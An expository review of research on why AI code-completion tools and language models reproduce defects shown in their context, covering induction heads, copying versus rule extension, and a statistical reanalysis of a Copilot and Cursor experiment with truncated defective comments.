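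The following example uses invented numbers throughout. A researcher runs 200 password-hashing prompts with harmless code and again with the full defect:

| Invented results | Defect with harmless code | No defect with harmless code |
|---|---|---|
| Defect with the full snippet | 52 | 46 |
| No defect with the full snippet | 14 | 88 |

The rate rises from 66 in 200 (33%) to 98 in 200 (49%). McNemar's test gives $(46-14)^2/60 \approx 17.1$. If the snippet had no effect, a result this large would occur by chance about four times in 100,000. An unpaired test on the same totals gives only 10.6. The snippet clearly affects the rate, but this result doesn't show why.

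When the fragment is cut before `1000`, 72 prompts yield the defect. Of these, 20 did not yield it with harmless code, while 14 other prompts yielded it only with harmless code. The test statistic is 1.06, which is not statistically significant. The estimated increase is 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −3 to +9, so a moderate amount of pattern completion remains possible.

With the constant changed to `1370`, the model writes 96 defects: 58 with `1370`, 30 with `1000` and 8 with other low numbers. None of the outputs with harmless code contained `1370`, so the 58 are strong evidence of copying. The increase in defects understates copying, because the total rose by only 30 while 58 outputs contain the copied number. Copying seems to have replaced about 28 defects that the model would have written anyway. The increase of 30 is therefore the relevant figure for how much harm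 the snippet did, while the 58 is more relevant to studying how the model works.

Published studies don't always analyze paired prompts as pairs. In *SoK*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) showed six models either the vulnerable or the patched version of the same 200 functions and asked them to write code. Vulnerabilities in the output increased by only 1.0% to 5.5% with the vulnerable version, and no increase was significant by Fisher's exact test. They concluded that models do not pick up vulnerabilities from context. However, Fisher's test treats the two sets of outputs as unrelated. Per model, they report an average of 47.8 vulnerabilities that appeared only with the vulnerable version and 31.2 that appeared only with the patched one. Putting those averages into McNemar's formula, which accounts for the pairing, gives about 3.5, just short of the usual significance threshold of 3.84. The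 averages are not quite consistent with the reported increases, since a difference of 16.6 in 200 functions would be 8.3%, more than the largest increase reported. Their null result looks less secure than they suggest, but the averages aren't enough to overturn it.

Huang and colleagues give totals for each condition, which don't show how many files gained or lost a defect. With the defective comment eight lines above the completion point, Cursor running Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 598 defects in 1,000 files, compared with 589 without the comment. That difference would be good evidence of an effect if nine files gained a defect and none lost one, but it would be noise if 109 gained one and 100 lost one.

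Even when the versions are paired, each needs several runs per file because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Files from one project are also not independent evidence. Yu and colleagues drew 67 of their 145 tasks from six projects, so they used the project rather than the task as the unit of statistical analysis.

### A task in which copying gives the wrong answer

The most thorough experiment of this kind uses made-up words. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, gave language models prompts like this one, which has the same structure as theirs but different words:

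```text
small tob = tob-ik
big fal = fal-ur
one mep = mep-os
many dir = dir-ath
small one kug = kug-ik-os
small many vel = vel-ik-ath
big one rin = rin-ur-os
big many zot =
```

The first four lines define an ending for each property, and the next three show combinations. The prompt never shows "big many". Combining the definitions gives `zot-ur-ath`, whereas reusing the endings of the closest example, "big one", gives `zot-ur-os`. Every prompt has new words and endings, so a model can't have memorized the answer.

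Yang and colleagues compare the probabilities that the model assigns to these two answers. With $p_c$ for the copied answer and $p_r$ for the one that follows the rule,

$$P(\text{copy}) = \frac{p_c}{p_c + p_r}.$$

Of 17 models, six had a $P(\text{copy})$ of at least 0.70 and so mostly favoured the copied answer. Eight were at 0.30 or below and mostly composed the right one, and three fell in between. Size did not determine how much a model copied. Pythia-12B scored 0.80, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.09. Within the Qwen3 family, however, larger models copied less, and $P(\text{copy})$ fell from 0.50 at 0.6 billion parameters to almost zero at 8 billion. Extra training on code made little difference. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 0.02 with or without it.

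$P(\text{copy})$ compares only these two answers, so a high score means that copying is more likely than composing, but the model may still rarely copy. Pythia-410M scored 0.91, yet when it wrote answers freely, it produced the copied form on only 13% of prompts and stopped after a single ending on more than half. High scores did go with lower ability, since the six high scorers wrote the correct form on at most 5% of prompts and the eight low scorers on 30% to 93%.

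Yang and colleagues then tested which part of the prompt controlled the choice. A language model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens, and they blocked attention from the answer's position to selected words while leaving those words in the prompt. In Pythia-2.8B, the copied answer was about eight times as likely as the correct one without blocking. When they blocked the conflicting ending of the closest example, the correct answer became about 13 times as likely as the copied one. Qwen3-8B strongly preferred the correct answer, but blocking the word for the requested property ("many" in the prompt above) made the copied answer more likely than the correct one. Blocking unrelated lines changed little.

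Deleting the closest example from the prompt gave similar results. It reversed the preference in two Pythia models but hardly affected Qwen3-8B. This is encouraging for research on code, because deleting a line doesn't require access to a model's internals.

Yang and colleagues replaced a model's internal representation of the requested property with that of the other value and checked whether the answer changed to match. The Pythia models wrote the newly requested combination in 59% to 69% of cases when the prompt already contained it, but in at most 8% when it did not. Qwen3-8B wrote it in 91% of cases when the prompt did not contain it. The copying models could therefore process the request, but they rarely produced a combination that was missing from the prompt.

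Saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different stages of training show a similar gap. Between 336 billion and 630 billion training tokens, the requested property began to influence the answer more than the closest example did. Accuracy on a four-way choice did not rise above chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model began to write the correct form with any regularity only at about 3.6 trillion. A test that recorded only right and wrong answers would not have detected the earlier change.

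The training experiments tried to turn copying models into composing ones. Yang and colleagues trained SmolLM2-1.7B for another billion tokens, replacing 3% of the text with artificial documents that define endings and then ask for combinations. $P(\text{copy})$ fell from 0.82 to nearly zero within the first 50 million tokens, and by the end the model wrote the correct form on 99% of prompts. Ordinary text did not have this effect, even when Yang and colleagues chose passages that define a term and later use it. In a smaller model, artificial documents worked about as well when every requested combination had already appeared with another word, so the model did not need to practise unseen combinations.

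Suppressing copying directly did much less. In the smaller model, a penalty almost eliminated attention from ten copy-favouring components to the closest ending. Removing this one route for copying did not enable the model to compose, and it still never wrote the correct form. The gains from training were also narrow. Training on exercises built from real documents, each with a label definition followed by a question about the label, raised accuracy with made-up labels by 17.6 percentage points on a question-classification set but did not change performance on the word-ending task.

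Yang and colleagues tested models on word endings, not code, and the variant they call a "code scheme" only replaces those endings with short symbols. The prompts also state the rule, and following it gives the right answer, whereas in a defective file the developer never states the flaw as a rule, and extending it gives the wrong answer. The copied answer attaches an old ending to a new word, so it is closer to near-copying than to verbatim copying. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, probably far fewer than leading commercial systems have. The experiment shows that copying and composing are separable and that models of similar size can differ sharply, but it doesn't show which of the two a code-completion tool does when the code contains a bug.

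### What closed products don't reveal

Huang and colleagues could not calculate $P(\text{copy})$ for Copilot or Cursor because they had no access to the probabilities of particular answers. They also could not change the generation settings or see the tools' instructions to the model. Both tools ran only through a graphical interface and capped the number of requests, which limited the study to 1,000 files.

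A researcher who can't see a model's output probabilities has to estimate them by running the same prompt repeatedly. Estimating a rate near 50% to within five percentage points takes about 400 runs, and an answer with a probability of one in a thousand usually won't appear in those runs. Probabilities also show how strongly a model favors a flaw. In *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026), models had to adapt existing code to a new setting, and in nearly 60% of the sampled cases they repeated the bug they should have fixed. They gave the bug's tokens an average probability of 0.983, but this doesn't show whether the tokens came from the prompt or from training.

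The hidden prompt is probably the more serious problem. A tool may shorten the file, drop the snippet or add code from elsewhere, and a cut before the deciding part is meaningless if another copy of that part reaches the model. Huang and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping one file in each folder and closing all others. An unusual constant offers a partial check. If `1370` appears in the output, the snippet almost certainly reached the model, but if it doesn't, either the tool left the snippet out or the model did not use it. Running the same prompts on an open model, where the researcher controls every token, can show which explanation is plausible, though the commercial tool may still behave differently.

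## How a language model copies text and how it extends a pattern

With an open model, a researcher can switch off one part of the network, or replace its output with what the same part produced for another prompt, and see whether the completion changes. Such experiments have identified parts of language models that copy text and, for a few artificial tasks, parts that apply a rule to new input. Most of these experiments used random tokens, trivia questions or arithmetic. They suggest how a model could reproduce a defect, but they don't measure how often it does so in real code.

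### The induction head

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates the list layer by layer. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns a weight to that token and every earlier one, then adds information from them to the token's list in proportion to the weights. A head "attends" to the tokens with high weights. The feed-forward part of the layer processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

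An induction head is an attention head that continues a sequence the way it continued earlier in the prompt. Suppose the prompt ends like this, and the model treats `range(` as one token:

```python
# for i in range(1, len(items)):
#     total += items[i]

for j in range(
```

In an early layer, a different head, called a previous-token head, adds a record of the preceding token to each token's numbers. The numbers for the `1` in the comment now record that it came after `range(`. In a later layer, the induction head operates at the prompt's last token, which is also `range(`. It attends to the `1` because that token is recorded as following `range(`, and it raises the logit of `1`. This makes the model more likely to start the new loop at 1 and skip the first item.

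Once the model has written `1`, the same two steps make the comma more likely, then `len(`, then `items`, so a pair of heads can reproduce a whole line. If the new loop should run over `prices`, another part of the model has to outweigh the induction head at that one token, which would produce a near-copy.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested for induction heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* by repeating a sequence of random tokens. During the repeat, an induction head must attend to the token that came next the first time and raise its logit. Because the sequence is random, the model can't have learned it in training. The rule works for any pair of tokens, so it doesn't depend on whether the code is correct. A `0` in a correct comment would get the same kind of boost as the faulty `1`.

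Olsson and colleagues examined 34 models and switched off attention heads more than 50,000 times. In small models built only from attention layers, removing induction heads greatly reduced how much the model benefited from earlier text. For large models, they had only correlational evidence that these heads account for most of this benefit. A more recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes the mechanism in larger models as more complex but still based on matching repeated sequences.

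An induction head of this literal kind can make the token that completes a defect more likely only if the prompt already contains that token. When the comment breaks off after `range(`, there is no `1` for the head to attend to. Olsson and colleagues suspected that similar heads also do a "fuzzy" version of this, in which the earlier passage only has to resemble the current one, but that version still needs an earlier example of what comes next.

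### Tokens that become likelier once they have appeared

Copying can also happen without a matching passage. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call this effect contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They asked five models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, questions such as what colour a mango is inside. Before each question they put a related fact, an unrelated fact or a single random word such as "Promotion". In all three cases, the added text made the models more likely to answer with a word from it. Without the added text, these words typically had a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and adding it could multiply that probability by 10 to 100. False statements had a larger effect than true ones.

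Mentioning a word in the prompt makes a model more likely to output it, but often not by enough to change the answer. When Niu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on capital cities, mentioning another capital raised its average rank among possible next tokens from 1,757 to 38, but the correct capital stayed first. Code might be more vulnerable where two continuations are nearly equally likely, such as starting a loop at 0 or 1. A comment that warns against `md5` could also make the function slightly more likely, because it puts `md5` in the prompt. Niu and colleagues did not test warnings or code.

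They then searched for the attention heads responsible. Switching off 36 of the model's 1,024 heads moved the distracting capital back to an average rank of 1,290, while accuracy in arithmetic, spelling correction and translation fell by 3% at most. Each kind of fact required switching off a different set of heads, between 3% and 11% of the total, so the set found for capital cities may have no effect on hash functions.

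### Copying the words and copying the meaning

Near-copying may use a partly separate mechanism. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) reports that models have "concept induction heads", which copy a whole word or name at once, as well as the token induction heads described above.

Feucht and colleagues distinguished concept heads from token heads by moving the output of single heads between prompts. For example, one tokenizer splits the word "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". In one prompt, the word appears after a random sequence, and the sequence then repeats up to the point where the word is due again. They took a head's output from just before that point and inserted it into a second prompt where the word had not appeared. If this raised the probability of "ax", the second piece, the head was probably carrying the whole word. To find token heads, they used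 random tokens and measured the effect on the next token. Few heads ranked high on both measures. The concept heads also tended to attend to the last piece of a word, while the token heads attended to the piece they were about to copy.

The more important test was to disable each group. Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words and had them write a second list that repeated, translated or otherwise changed the first. They ran 1,024 prompts per task and replaced the output of the chosen heads with its average over ordinary text. For Llama-2-7B, the results were roughly as follows:

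| Task | Token heads disabled | Concept heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Copy nonsense tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Copy English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Little change | Gets worse |

With either group of heads disabled, the model could still copy English words by using the other group. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, but in Pythia-6.9B the effect of disabling token heads was less clear. The separation between the groups was also weaker for single-token words, which token heads may also help translate.

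In one code example, Feucht and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B a Python loop that collects the items at even positions in a list and prompted it to copy the loop. The model copied the loop exactly when all its heads were working, but with the 32 strongest token heads disabled, it wrote a list comprehension, a more compact Python construct.

If a model can carry over what code does without copying its text, a flaw might get past filters that block long matches with flagged code. But the loop in the example was correct, and one snippet isn't enough to tell how often this happens. The systematic experiments were about words, and a representation of "waxwing" is much simpler than one of a loop that skips its first item.

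### Wrong answers in the examples

Researchers had looked for heads that copy mistakes before they knew of these two groups. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) start from the observation that Codex writes worse code after bad code, but their experiments use text classification. They gave 11 models up to 40 labelled examples followed by a new item to label. In the false version, they swapped the labels consistently, so that in a toy dataset "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" might all be labelled "sport".

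GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, averaged 65.5% accuracy over 14 datasets after correct examples and 37.4% after false ones. General confusion could explain some of this drop, but not the model's choice of wrong labels. On tasks with more than two labels, it increasingly chose the specific wrong label that the swap predicted, about twice as often after 40 false examples as at the start.

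To see where the error arose, Halawi and colleagues converted the numbers at each intermediate layer into an answer, as if that layer were the last. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same after correct and false examples. In GPT-J, the two diverged between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every dataset, at what the researchers call the critical layer. After that, accuracy rose with correct examples and fell with false ones. Skipping everything after layer 16 raised accuracy after false examples to 47.7%, so in this setting the model had computed a better answer than the one it gave. The same change lowered accuracy after correct examples by only 1.5 percentage points.

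Much of the loss in accuracy came from attention heads in the late layers, which Halawi and colleagues call "false induction heads". For the new item "beet", one of these heads attended to the false label "sport" after the earlier vegetables and raised that label's logit. The researchers used only the toy dataset to pick the five strongest heads, then removed them. Across the 14 other datasets, this shrank the accuracy gap between correct and false examples by 38.9% on average, while removing five random heads did little. When only half of the labels were false, which is probably closer to a real file with good and bad code, removing the five heads closed about 15% of the gap.

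This is copying by the definitions used here, because the wrong label is in the prompt. But the match is abstract, since "beet" had not appeared before and the head found the label by matching it to other vegetables. A model might similarly copy `md5` from one password function into another that has different names and structure.

The feed-forward layers can contribute to copying as well. In *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024) define a copying error as a wrong answer that matches the answer to one of the examples in the prompt. They had models count the vowels in words and estimated how much each neuron (a single unit in the network) shifted probability from the right count to the counts in the examples. Then they set the weights of the neurons with the largest estimated shifts in one layer to zero.

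The improvement carried over to tasks that Ali and colleagues had not used to choose which neurons to remove. With one example of capitalizing a letter, accuracy rose from 24% to 51% in OPT-350M and from 24% to 53% in GPT-2 Small. The benefit was smaller when four examples made the prompt clearer. OPT-350M rose from 92% to 97%, and GPT-2 Small was already at 100%. Removing the same number of random neurons did not help OPT-350M.

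These numbers come from very small models, and the definition probably overstates copying because most words have only a few vowels, so a wrong count will often match one of the examples by chance. The gains on other tasks are better evidence that the neurons favour copying. Those gains contrast with the word-ending experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which suppressing one copying route in a small model did not make it compose the right answer. Reducing copying seems to help only if the model has another way to produce the answer.

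### Applying an error to new sums

None of the mechanisms so far explains how a model could produce a deciding part that the prompt does not contain. The best evidence on this comes from arithmetic. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models sums whose answers are all one too high:

```text
1+1=3
2+2=5
3+3=
```

Ordinary arithmetic gives 6, and extending the error gives 7. A literal induction head would promote 3 and 5, the tokens that followed earlier equals signs.

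Ye and colleagues tested six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 100 prompts with up to 32 example sums. They kept the answer that extends the error out of the example answers. All six models learned to add the extra 1, and more examples always helped. With eight examples, Llama-3-8B and Phi-4 were almost perfect. The answer that extends the error could still appear in the prompt as one of the numbers to add, and contextual entrainment might then make it more likely. But entrainment would do the same for every other number in the prompt, so it can't explain why the models chose that answer so reliably.

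To find the parts responsible, Ye and colleagues ran Gemma-2-9B on the faulty sums, $x_1$, and on the same sums with correct answers, $x_0$. They replaced a head's output in the first run with its output in the second and let the change pass to a chosen later part of the network. Let $M$ be the intact model, $M'$ the altered one, and $F$ the logit of the ordinary answer (here 6) minus the logit of the answer that extends the error (7). The effect of the change is

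$$r = \frac{F(M',x_1)-F(M,x_1)}{F(M,x_1)-F(M,x_0)}.$$

An $r$ of 0 means the replacement had no effect. At −100%, the model favours the ordinary answer as strongly as it does after correct sums. One head in layer 39 had an $r$ of −27% on its own.

This search found three groups of heads. Ye and colleagues think they work as follows. At the first equals sign, the early layers compute the ordinary answer, 2, but the next token is 3. At that 3, previous-token heads attend to the equals sign before it and record the discrepancy. At the last equals sign, a second group, the "function induction heads", attend to the earlier wrong answers and carry forward the change, which is to add one. The third group, in the last two layers, probably combines this change with the ordinary sum, 6, to give 7. This resembles an ordinary induction head, except that the heads carry forward a change to the answer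 instead of a token.

Disabling just six function induction heads reduced accuracy on the faulty sums from 86% to 0%. The model went back to ordinary addition and got every sum right. Disabling six random heads had almost no effect. Ye and colleagues also added the heads' output to an unrelated prompt of the form `2=2`, `3=`, where the model would normally repeat the 3, and this shifted its answer towards 4. Each head contributed only part of the add-one operation. One promoted the next number up, another promoted all higher digits, and others suppressed the original number or the one below it.

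This is probably the clearest known case of a model extending a faulty rule without copying. The model's answer doesn't appear in the examples, the model can still do the sum correctly, and removing a few identified heads restores the correct result. Some models also produced new combinations in the word-ending experiment, but there the rule gave the right answer.

The faulty sums provide far stronger evidence for a rule than a single off-by-one loop in a file, surrounded by correct ones. The sums all contain the same error, so a reasonable reader would conclude that 7 is the intended answer. Gemma also needed many of them, reaching 33% accuracy with four examples and 86% with sixteen. The heads that Ye and colleagues found don't fully explain the behaviour.

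The same six heads did matter in other tasks. Ye and colleagues disabled them while the model added two to each sum, shifted the letters of multiple-choice answers by one, encoded letters with a simple cipher, or added numbers in base 8. Accuracy fell substantially in all four tasks, though the model kept some of its ability in the multiple-choice and cipher tasks. All four involve some kind of shift, so it's unclear whether similar heads could represent a rule such as "don't check the user's permissions".

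Some sums have the same digits in base 8 as in base 10, while others need one or both digits changed. The model correctly left the digits alone in 93% of cases where no change was needed, but changed both digits in only 16% of cases where both needed changing. It had learned part of the adjustment but not the condition for applying it. Flaws that occur only under certain conditions may therefore be harder for a model to extend than flaws that occur everywhere.

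### What researchers have found inside code models

Apart from the rewritten loop, the evidence for these copying and rule-extending mechanisms comes from toy tasks and ordinary text. Interpretability research on code has mostly examined whether a model represents code as correct or incorrect. That work is relevant, but it doesn't show how a bug gets from the prompt into the output.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which reports 2024 work on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, found an internal signal for errors in code. The method trains a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break a model's internal numbers into "features" that each respond to a particular kind of content. One feature responded to a misspelled variable, `rihgt`, in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in English prose. It also responded to division by zero and invalid function arguments.

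The feature also affected the output. When the researchers forced it to a high value after correct code, the model invented an error message. When they forced it to a low value after the code with `rihgt`, the model gave the result the code would have produced without the mistake. When they also added another Python input marker to the end of the prompt, the model rewrote the function with the variable spelled correctly, though this depended on details of the prompt. A signal like this could in principle lead from bad code to more bad code without copying. The experiment doesn't show that it does, because the unaltered model responded to the bug with an error message and did not repeat it.

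Changing such signals is not yet a good way to prevent bugs. Tahimic and Cheng (2025) looked for similar features in the small model Gemma-2-2B in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*. Pushing the model towards "correct" fixed 4.04% of its wrong solutions but broke 14.66% of its right ones. In a more successful example from *CodeCircuit* (2026), suppressing one feature made a model write `high = mid - 1` instead of the faulty `high = mid` in a search function. In both studies, the model produced bugs that were not in the prompt.

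A model may determine some types of defect earlier than others. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) tried to use a model's internal numbers at the end of the prompt to predict whether the code it wrote next would be vulnerable. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, predictions scored 0.753 for flaws in input handling, which need a structural repair, and 0.674 for flaws that depend on one value or keyword. The paper suggests that models determine structure early and single values only when they reach them. If so, an induction head could still influence a value such as the `1` in `range(1, ...)` just before the model writes it. However, the difference in scores is modest, and other explanations are possible.

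A model may also use different parts to identify vulnerable code than to identify safe code. *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) tested a model on code samples it had already classified correctly as vulnerable or safe. With layer 10 disabled, the model still classified 96.9% of the safe samples correctly, but only 19.3% of the vulnerable ones. The model was classifying code, so the result doesn't show whether it would use the same parts to complete a line.

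Real completions are harder to study than prepared examples. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) examined StarCoder2, an open family of code models, on Java files that were not in its training data. Katzy and colleagues used attention weights alone to predict whether a completion would be correct, with 55% to 70% accuracy depending on the task. Switching off selected heads increased the model's accuracy by up to 13.6%, so some heads evidently make ordinary code completion less accurate, but switching off too many made the model collapse. The study did not test whether the harmful heads copy defects.

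In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) studied how misleading text in a prompt affects code models. They wrote 45 short Python functions in three versions. In one, the names and comments matched the code. In the other two, a small change to the text or the code created a contradiction, such as a comment about even numbers above code that selects odd ones. Four open models, including one specialised in Python, often followed the misleading text when predicting the output or writing tests. The researchers then moved the models' internal activations between matching and contradictory versions. The change that mattered was at the edited words or code in early layers, a few tokens later in middle layers, and at the end of the prompt in late layers.

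Comments can therefore affect how a model interprets working code, and researchers can trace that influence through the layers. How often this happens is less certain, because Abdelsalam and colleagues kept only examples that misled at least one of the four models. The comments in those examples also described what the code should do, while a commented-out defect contains code that the model might reuse.

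*From Observation to Explanation* (2026), a research plan with early results, examines errors in the generated code itself. Programs often import a library under a short name, or alias, and a model sometimes uses the wrong one. When the researchers replaced the model's internal numbers for the surrounding context, its choice of alias changed, even between two names for the same library. They conclude that these errors come from retrieving information from the context, not from a failure to learn the right name.

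This study comes closest, among those on code, to identifying a mechanism for copying a shown defect, though a wrong alias is a fairly simple case. A comparable test of pattern completion could use two prompts that differ only in whether a commented-out `for` loop starts at 0 or 1, and ask for a `while` loop that counts down. If moving the output of a few attention heads from one prompt to the other determined whether the new loop missed the first item, those heads would carry information about the flaw itself, not just its text.

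## Deleting half of a defective comment: what the experiment shows

Copilot and Cursor are closed products, so outside researchers can't trace a defect through their models' attention heads, but they can change the prompt and count the defects in the output. Huang and colleagues put defective snippets into files as comments, then repeated the test with the second half of every comment deleted. The defects still appeared more often than with no comment, and the researchers concluded that the tools "do not simply copy the defective code from the context". Their counts support this conclusion better for Cursor than for Copilot, and pattern completion is only one possible explanation for the results in both tools.

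### How the experiment worked

Each of the 1,000 samples began as a Python file in which CodeQL had found a defect. Huang and colleagues cut out the defective lines, recorded the type of defect and its line number, and turned the lines into a comment. The tool then had to fill the gap. Besides the vulnerabilities and maintainability issues, the samples include 376 labeled only "defect", 48 reliability issues, 20 modularity issues and 9 correctness issues.

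The researchers placed the comment in 11 positions, from eight lines above the completion point to three lines below it. This produced 11,000 prompts, which they ran in both tools, with GPT-4o and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CodeQL then scanned the completed files. A completion counted as defective only if the original type of defect reappeared in the original place. This makes a general drop in code quality a less likely explanation for any increase in defects, although a model that writes worse code might also make the original mistake more often.

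For comparison, the tools also completed the same files with no inserted comment and with randomly chosen, harmless commented-out code of the same length.

The count could include alerts triggered by the inserted comment itself, whatever the tool wrote, because CodeQL's *Commented-out code* rule classes such comments as a maintainability problem. This would affect any samples labelled with that rule, and Huang and colleagues do not mention excluding them. The effect was probably small, because harmless comments would have triggered the same alert, and in Copilot they made little difference when placed above the completion point.

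### The effect of the whole comment

The whole defective comment raised the defect count above the base rate (394 to 589 defective files per 1,000) at every position, for both tools and both models. The average relative increase ranged from 20.69% (Copilot with Claude) to 25.07% (Cursor with GPT-4o). The comment added an average of 86 to 128 defective files per 1,000. The largest increase was 58.17%, in Copilot with Claude, where a comment three lines below the completion point raised the count from 416 to 658.

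Harmless comments always led to fewer defects than defective ones, so the content of the comment mattered as well as its presence. Modularity issues reappeared most often, but with only 20 samples the ranking isn't reliable. Vulnerabilities reappeared less often, which Huang and colleagues think may be because the developers made special efforts to prevent the most serious flaws.

Comments below the completion point raised Copilot's defect count by 44% to 58%, compared with 5% to 13% for comments above it. Cursor showed no such pattern with the same two models, so the cause probably lies in how Copilot builds its prompts or processes the output. Research on models without an editor fits this explanation. *Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) reports results with confidence intervals for ten open models. It tested written instructions in comments instead of disabled code,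 and found that the instructions led to vulnerable code wherever they appeared in the file.

Huang and colleagues suspect that fill-in-the-middle is responsible. That explains how a comment below the gap reaches the model, but not why it has more than four times the effect of one above. Distance doesn't explain the difference either if Copilot uses the usual fill-in-the-middle order, which puts a comment one line above the gap and a comment one line below it almost next to each other in the prompt. Yet moving the comment from above the gap to below it raised the count with GPT-4o from 432 to 567.

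The position effect also inflates Copilot's averages. Three of the 11 positions are below the completion point, but in the researchers' survey only 7.28% of commented-out code was one to three lines below similar live code, while 62.98% was one to eight lines above it. Weighting the two groups by these shares lowers Copilot's average increase from 22.54% to about 16% with GPT-4o, and from 20.69% to about 13% with Claude.

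Copilot also reproduced the defect more often when the comment had blank lines around it. However, the researchers sorted their existing prompts by layout instead of adding or removing blank lines, so the difference could come from the kinds of files in each group.

### The effect of half the comment

For the main test, Huang and colleagues deleted the last 50% of the characters in each defective comment and ran all 11 positions again. The count was still higher than with no comment in every case. How much of the effect survived can be worked out from the averages. Let $B$ be the number of defects with no comment, $F$ the average with the full comment and $T$ the average with the truncated one. Then

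$$\text{surviving share} = \frac{T-B}{F-B}.$$

For Copilot with GPT-4o, this is $(431.64-394)/(482.82-394) = 37.64/88.82$, or about 42%. The same calculation for all four combinations gives:

| Tool and model | No comment | Whole comment, average | Half comment, average | Surviving share of extra defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, GPT-4o | 394 | 482.82 (+22.54%) | 431.64 (+9.55%) | 42% |
| Copilot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 416 | 502.09 (+20.69%) | 474.73 (+14.12%) | 68% |
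| Cursor, GPT-4o | 426 | 532.82 (+25.07%) | 562.27 (+31.99%) | 128% |
| Cursor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 589 | 716.82 (+21.70%) | 694.82 (+17.97%) | 83% |

In Cursor with GPT-4o, half of a defective comment led to more defective files than the whole comment did. The next table shows the average number of extra defective files per 1,000, compared with no comment, for comments above and below the completion point.

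| Tool and model | Whole, above | Half, above | Whole, below | Half, below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, GPT-4o | 46 | 18 | 204 | 90 |
| Copilot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32 | 24 | 230 | 152 |
| Cursor, GPT-4o | 105 | 123 | 113 | 171 |
| Cursor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 119 | 94 | 151 | 137 |

Huang and colleagues argue that a tool that only copied could not restore the deleted half of a comment. Because the shortened comments still led to extra defects, they conclude that the tools must have inferred the rest from the fragment and the surrounding code. This argument works only if the increase in defects is real, the deleted half contained the part that makes the code defective, and the missing text did not come from elsewhere, such as the training data.

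### How much could be noise

The paper gives no significance tests or error ranges, but a rough standard error is easy to calculate. If two counts came from separate samples of 1,000 files, with defect rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard error of their difference would be

$$\sqrt{1000\,p_1(1-p_1) + 1000\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Copilot with GPT-4o, for example, wrote 394 defects with no comment and 413 with half a comment eight lines above the completion point. The standard error is about 22, so chance could easily produce a difference of up to 43 (1.96 standard errors), which is more than the 19 observed.

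By this rule, 28 of the 44 increases after the cut are too large to dismiss as noise. The other 16 are all of Copilot's results for comments above the completion point, where the increases range from 10 to 36. In Copilot with Claude, even the whole comment produced no clear increase at any of those eight positions.

The rule is probably too strict, because every condition used the same files. For paired counts, the standard error is roughly the square root of the number of files whose outcome changed in either direction. If 60 outcomes changed, the standard error would be about 8, and a difference of 19 would be good evidence of an effect. If 200 changed, it would be about 14, and 19 could still be noise. The published totals don't show how many changed.

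All 16 differences are positive, but they are not independent, because each model's eight comparisons use the same no-comment count. If that count were low by chance, all eight increases would be too large. Rerunning the same prompts could plausibly shift it by up to about 15 files in either direction, which is close to the average increases of 18 and 24 that these comments produced. The surviving share would change too. Copilot's 42% with GPT-4o would be 31% if the no-comment count were 15 higher, and 51% if it were 15 lower.

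At these eight positions, Copilot's counts with the harmless comments stayed close to 394 and 416. Those two counts were therefore probably not unusually low, and a small real effect seems more likely than no effect.

### Whether the cut removed the flaw

Deleting half the characters doesn't necessarily delete the flaw. Here are two invented comments:

```python
# except:
#     log.warning("could not read the settings file")

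# cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '%s'" % name)
```

In the first comment, the bare `except:` catches every error, including ones the program should not ignore. It remains after the cut, so a model can still copy it. The flaw in the database query is at the end, where the code inserts a name directly into the query and lets an attacker change what the query does. Half of that comment ends just after `FROM`. A safe query could start the same way, so the fragment neither contains the flaw nor hints at it.

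If the tools only copied, the share of extra defects that survived the cut should roughly equal the share of comments that kept the part that makes the code defective. That share would be about half if those parts were spread evenly along the comments. Copilot's shares of surviving extra defects were 42% and 68%, on either side of half, so copying alone could account for them.

Copilot's results for comments below the completion point also fit copying well. Deleting the second half of these comments reduced the count by 61 to 132 files, depending on the position and the model, which is far more than noise would explain. Much of the effect in Copilot therefore depended on the deleted text. This doesn't rule out pattern completion, which could also weaken when the model has less of the pattern.

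Cursor's results are harder to explain by copying. Copying alone could account for its 83% with Claude only if the deciding part of most comments were in the first half. It can't account for the 128% with GPT-4o unless a fragment encourages copying more than the whole comment does.

All four combinations of tool and model used the same 1,000 comments, so one value of $f$ should fit them all, but only roughly, because the extra defects may come from different files in each combination. If $f$ is near 0.5, Cursor must have done more than copy. If it is 0.8 or higher, copying could explain most of Cursor's results, but the cut must have made Copilot less likely to copy flaws that were still in the prompt. To find out, someone would have to mark the deciding part in each snippet and separately analyze the comments that kept it and those that lost it. Huang and colleagues do not report such an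 analysis.

### The `ssl.wrap_socket` example

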